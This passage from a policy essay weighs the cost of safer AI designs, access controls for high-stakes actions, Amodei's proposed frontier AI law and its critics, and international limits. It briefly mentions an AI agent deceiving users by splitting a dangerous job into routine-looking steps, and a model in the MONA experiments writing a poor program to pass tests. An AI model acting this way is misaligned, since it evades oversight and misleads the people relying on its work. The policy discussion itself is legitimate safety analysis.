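A safer AI design has better prospects if it also frees a country from American suppliers. Canada and Germany have this reason to buy one, apart from safety. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) presents their cooperation as a way to depend less on foreign technology, and names LawZero's work as a possible area for it. Dow likewise wanted the Xe-100 reactor mainly for its heat.

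However, the announced money pays for research and computing and includes no promise to buy. A ministry that bought a weaker system would have to explain to its staff why they could not use the agents available to everyone else. Officials might also write the specification so closely around one supplier's system that a better design could not qualify later.

### Using costly systems only where the stakes are high

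Neither a government nor a company has to use an expensive system for everything. It could reserve the safer system for work where a mistake would be very costly, such as changing the controls of a power grid, and use ordinary models for the rest. The extra cost is then:

increase in total cost = share of actions sent to the safer system × (cost multiple − 1)

If 1% of actions cost ten times as much, the total cost rises by 9%, because 99 actions at $1 and one at $10 come to $109 instead of $100. The table shows the same calculation for the penalties measured for predictive guardrails on digital tasks (6.3 times the tokens) and for weight-sparse models (100 to 1,000 times the computing).

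| Cost multiple | 0.1% of actions | 1% of actions | 5% of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 times | 0.5% | 5% | 27% |
| 10 times | 0.9% | 9% | 45% |
| 100 times | 10% | 99% | 495% |
| 1,000 times | 100% | 999% | 4,995% |

Many businesses can afford a safer system that costs ten times as much per action if they use it selectively. If it costs a thousand times as much, sending it just one action in 1,000 still doubles the total cost.

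The calculation assumes that someone can pick out the dangerous actions beforehand. If 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous, a screening program that catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones sends 95 dangerous actions and 4,995 harmless ones to the safer system. If that system costs ten times as much per action, the total cost rises by 46%, compared with 0.9% under perfect screening, and five dangerous actions still go to the ordinary model. To keep the increase to about 9%, the program would have to flag fewer than 1% of the harmless actions. It would also have to be cheap to run, since it checks every action. A screening program that used as many tokens as the predictive guardrail would cost more than it saved.

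Some dangers arise only when several actions are combined. In the MONA experiments, the easy tests looked harmless until the model wrote a poor program to pass them. An agent trying to deceive its users could also split a dangerous job into pieces that each look routine.

Controlling access is more promising than judging each action. A company could give only the safer system the passwords for payments, backups or grid controls, just as it lets only some employees make payments from its bank account. An ordinary agent would have to send the safer system a request. The company would then have to identify its dangerous equipment, which is much easier than predicting everything an agent might do. This would not help where the dangerous output is text, such as instructions for making a weapon, because an ordinary model can write them without a password.

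Someone also has to decide which uses count as high stakes. A bank will protect its own accounts without being told to, but it has less reason to pay for safety when the possible victims are strangers. A government might therefore have to specify some of the high-stakes uses.

### Amodei's plan for all frontier developers

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline of a federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow it down. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises the five principles:

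- Developers would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed private testers would examine the models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.
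- Beyond certain capability thresholds, developers could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker form of the waiting period. It will wait 14 days, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

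Other companies support parts of the plan. By July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each called for independent testing and an American-led body, though they disagreed about Washington's role (Constantin, 2026, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). In September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown. According to Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. This may improve the prospects for a bill.

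The power to block a model's release would matter a great deal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an earlier blueprint in which a federal agency would test models before release but could not block them. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the rule would depend on the agency having enough staff and equipment to finish on time. Amodei's testers could block a model, but if there were too few of them, finished models would have to wait to be tested.

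### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In remarks VandeHei and Allen quote, he describes the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and says they cannot work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

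The second part of his objection is weak if the law covers only companies at or near the frontier, because most small custom models would fall outside it. The part about fixed costs is stronger. Suppose testing and evaluators cost each developer $50 million a year. A company with $10 billion in annual sales would pay 0.5% of its sales, while LawZero would pay a quarter of its $200 million every year. LawZero would owe nothing while its system was far behind the frontier, but it would have to start paying just as the new design became good enough to compete.

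Another critique, *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), points out that the old American airline regulator approved no new trunk carrier in 40 years. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because the big companies wrote the rules in the first place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but objects to letting a leading company decide how fast the whole industry should move.

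*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had also argued in September that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay proves him right up to a point. But Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delayed much longer could lose its place, and its rivals could still release whatever they liked. That is a good reason for a common rule, though it does not show that Anthropic should design it.

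Congress could reduce the advantage to large companies by paying for the tests itself. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and thinks government-run assessments could be faster than a new private industry of assessors. Differences between state laws might also add to a small developer's costs. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, whereas Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had suggested in June that federal law should override state law on a narrow set of safety functions. American railways came to support a single national coupler standard after several states passed conflicting ones.

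### Could the rules shut out a different design?

The five principles don't require developers to use today's architecture. But officials may measure capability and safety in ways that don't suit other designs, since nearly all their experience will be with ordinary models. The NRC had a similar problem when it tried to apply rules for light-water reactors to reactors that don't use water.

A threshold based on training computation would especially disadvantage weight-sparse models, which need so much extra computation that they could exceed the threshold while still far too weak to be dangerous. Scientist AI might instead have trouble with a capability measure based on perplexity, which ordinarily means how well a model predicts text. Parekh reports that Amodei has credited OpenAI for a new measure of this kind. A system built to make accurate predictions could score very highly on it even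 though the system has no goals and cannot act.

Safety tests have the opposite problem. Evaluators can put an ordinary agent in a simulated office and see whether it breaks the rules, but the case for Scientist AI rests largely on a mathematical argument whose main quantities no one can yet compute. A regulator that accepted only behavioural tests would ignore this argument, but accepting it without good evidence would be the mistake that worried the National Research Council when designers asked to leave out the containment.

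The NRC's Part 53 rules give applicants for any type of reactor some choice in how they show it is safe. An AI law could give developers a similar choice and set thresholds for each system according to what it can do in the world. The law would need safeguards against abuse, because a developer would have an incentive to apply under the lighter rules with a predictor and then add code that turns it into an agent.

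Amodei's fifth principle could help a safer design. If developers had to show matching gains in safety to train a stronger model, a company with a demonstrably safer architecture could go ahead while its rivals waited. It would then earn money from its extra safety, which reactor builders rarely could. But ordinary models might also pass with better training and more filters, and developers would probably try that first because they already know how.

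### When to act

A mandate for a particular design would be premature. The American laws that spread air brakes and safer matches required things that companies could already buy, whereas nobody has built a full-scale Scientist AI. Grants, however, can come too late, because helping a design catch up costs more the further ahead its competitor gets, as it would have for rivals of the light-water reactor. This favours funding trials now and deciding what to require once there are results.

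It also means relying on a legislature that moves much more slowly than the industry. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares Congress to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. AI models took four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. American railways had seven years, including an extension, to fit couplers and brakes. An AI law with a similar schedule could take effect when the models it described were no longer in use.

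Congress could leave the details to an agency and let it revise them often. But a new administration can reverse an agency's rules more easily than a law, as the chemical and table saw industries found. Congress might sensibly write the duty to pass a test and the power to block a model into law, and leave the tests themselves to the agency. Bengio does not expect enough regulation in time, even though the AI companies are asking for it. He wants safety-minded staff to leave those companies for organisations like his.

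### Rules that stop at the border

An American law would bind American developers, and perhaps foreign companies that sell in the United States. It would not stop a Chinese company from training a model at home and selling it elsewhere. Governments could turn away single-hulled tankers at their ports and white phosphorus matches at customs, but anyone can download an open-weight model without it passing through either.

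According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each new generation of American models had to wait 60 to 90 days, and each wait shortened the lead by the same amount, two or three waits would use up a six-month lead, and four to six would use up a twelve-month lead. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that Chinese developers lose no time and that American companies make no progress while they wait. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which could slow Chinese developers and preserve more of the lead.

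An agreement between governments would deal with the problem more directly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control, according to VandeHei and Allen. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Neither step yet limits what anyone may build. The treaty against white phosphorus matches took well over a decade to reach some countries. If the economists at Chicago are right, a believable promise to slow down could persuade some rivals to do the same, but a foreign government would need a way to check that American companies were keeping it.

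This problem affects funding for a safer design less than it affects a waiting period or a ban. Canada and Germany can fund LawZero without slowing any of their own companies, and if LawZero publishes a method that works, developers in China can use it too. They would still have to choose to use it, which is more likely if the method is cheap or makes the product better.
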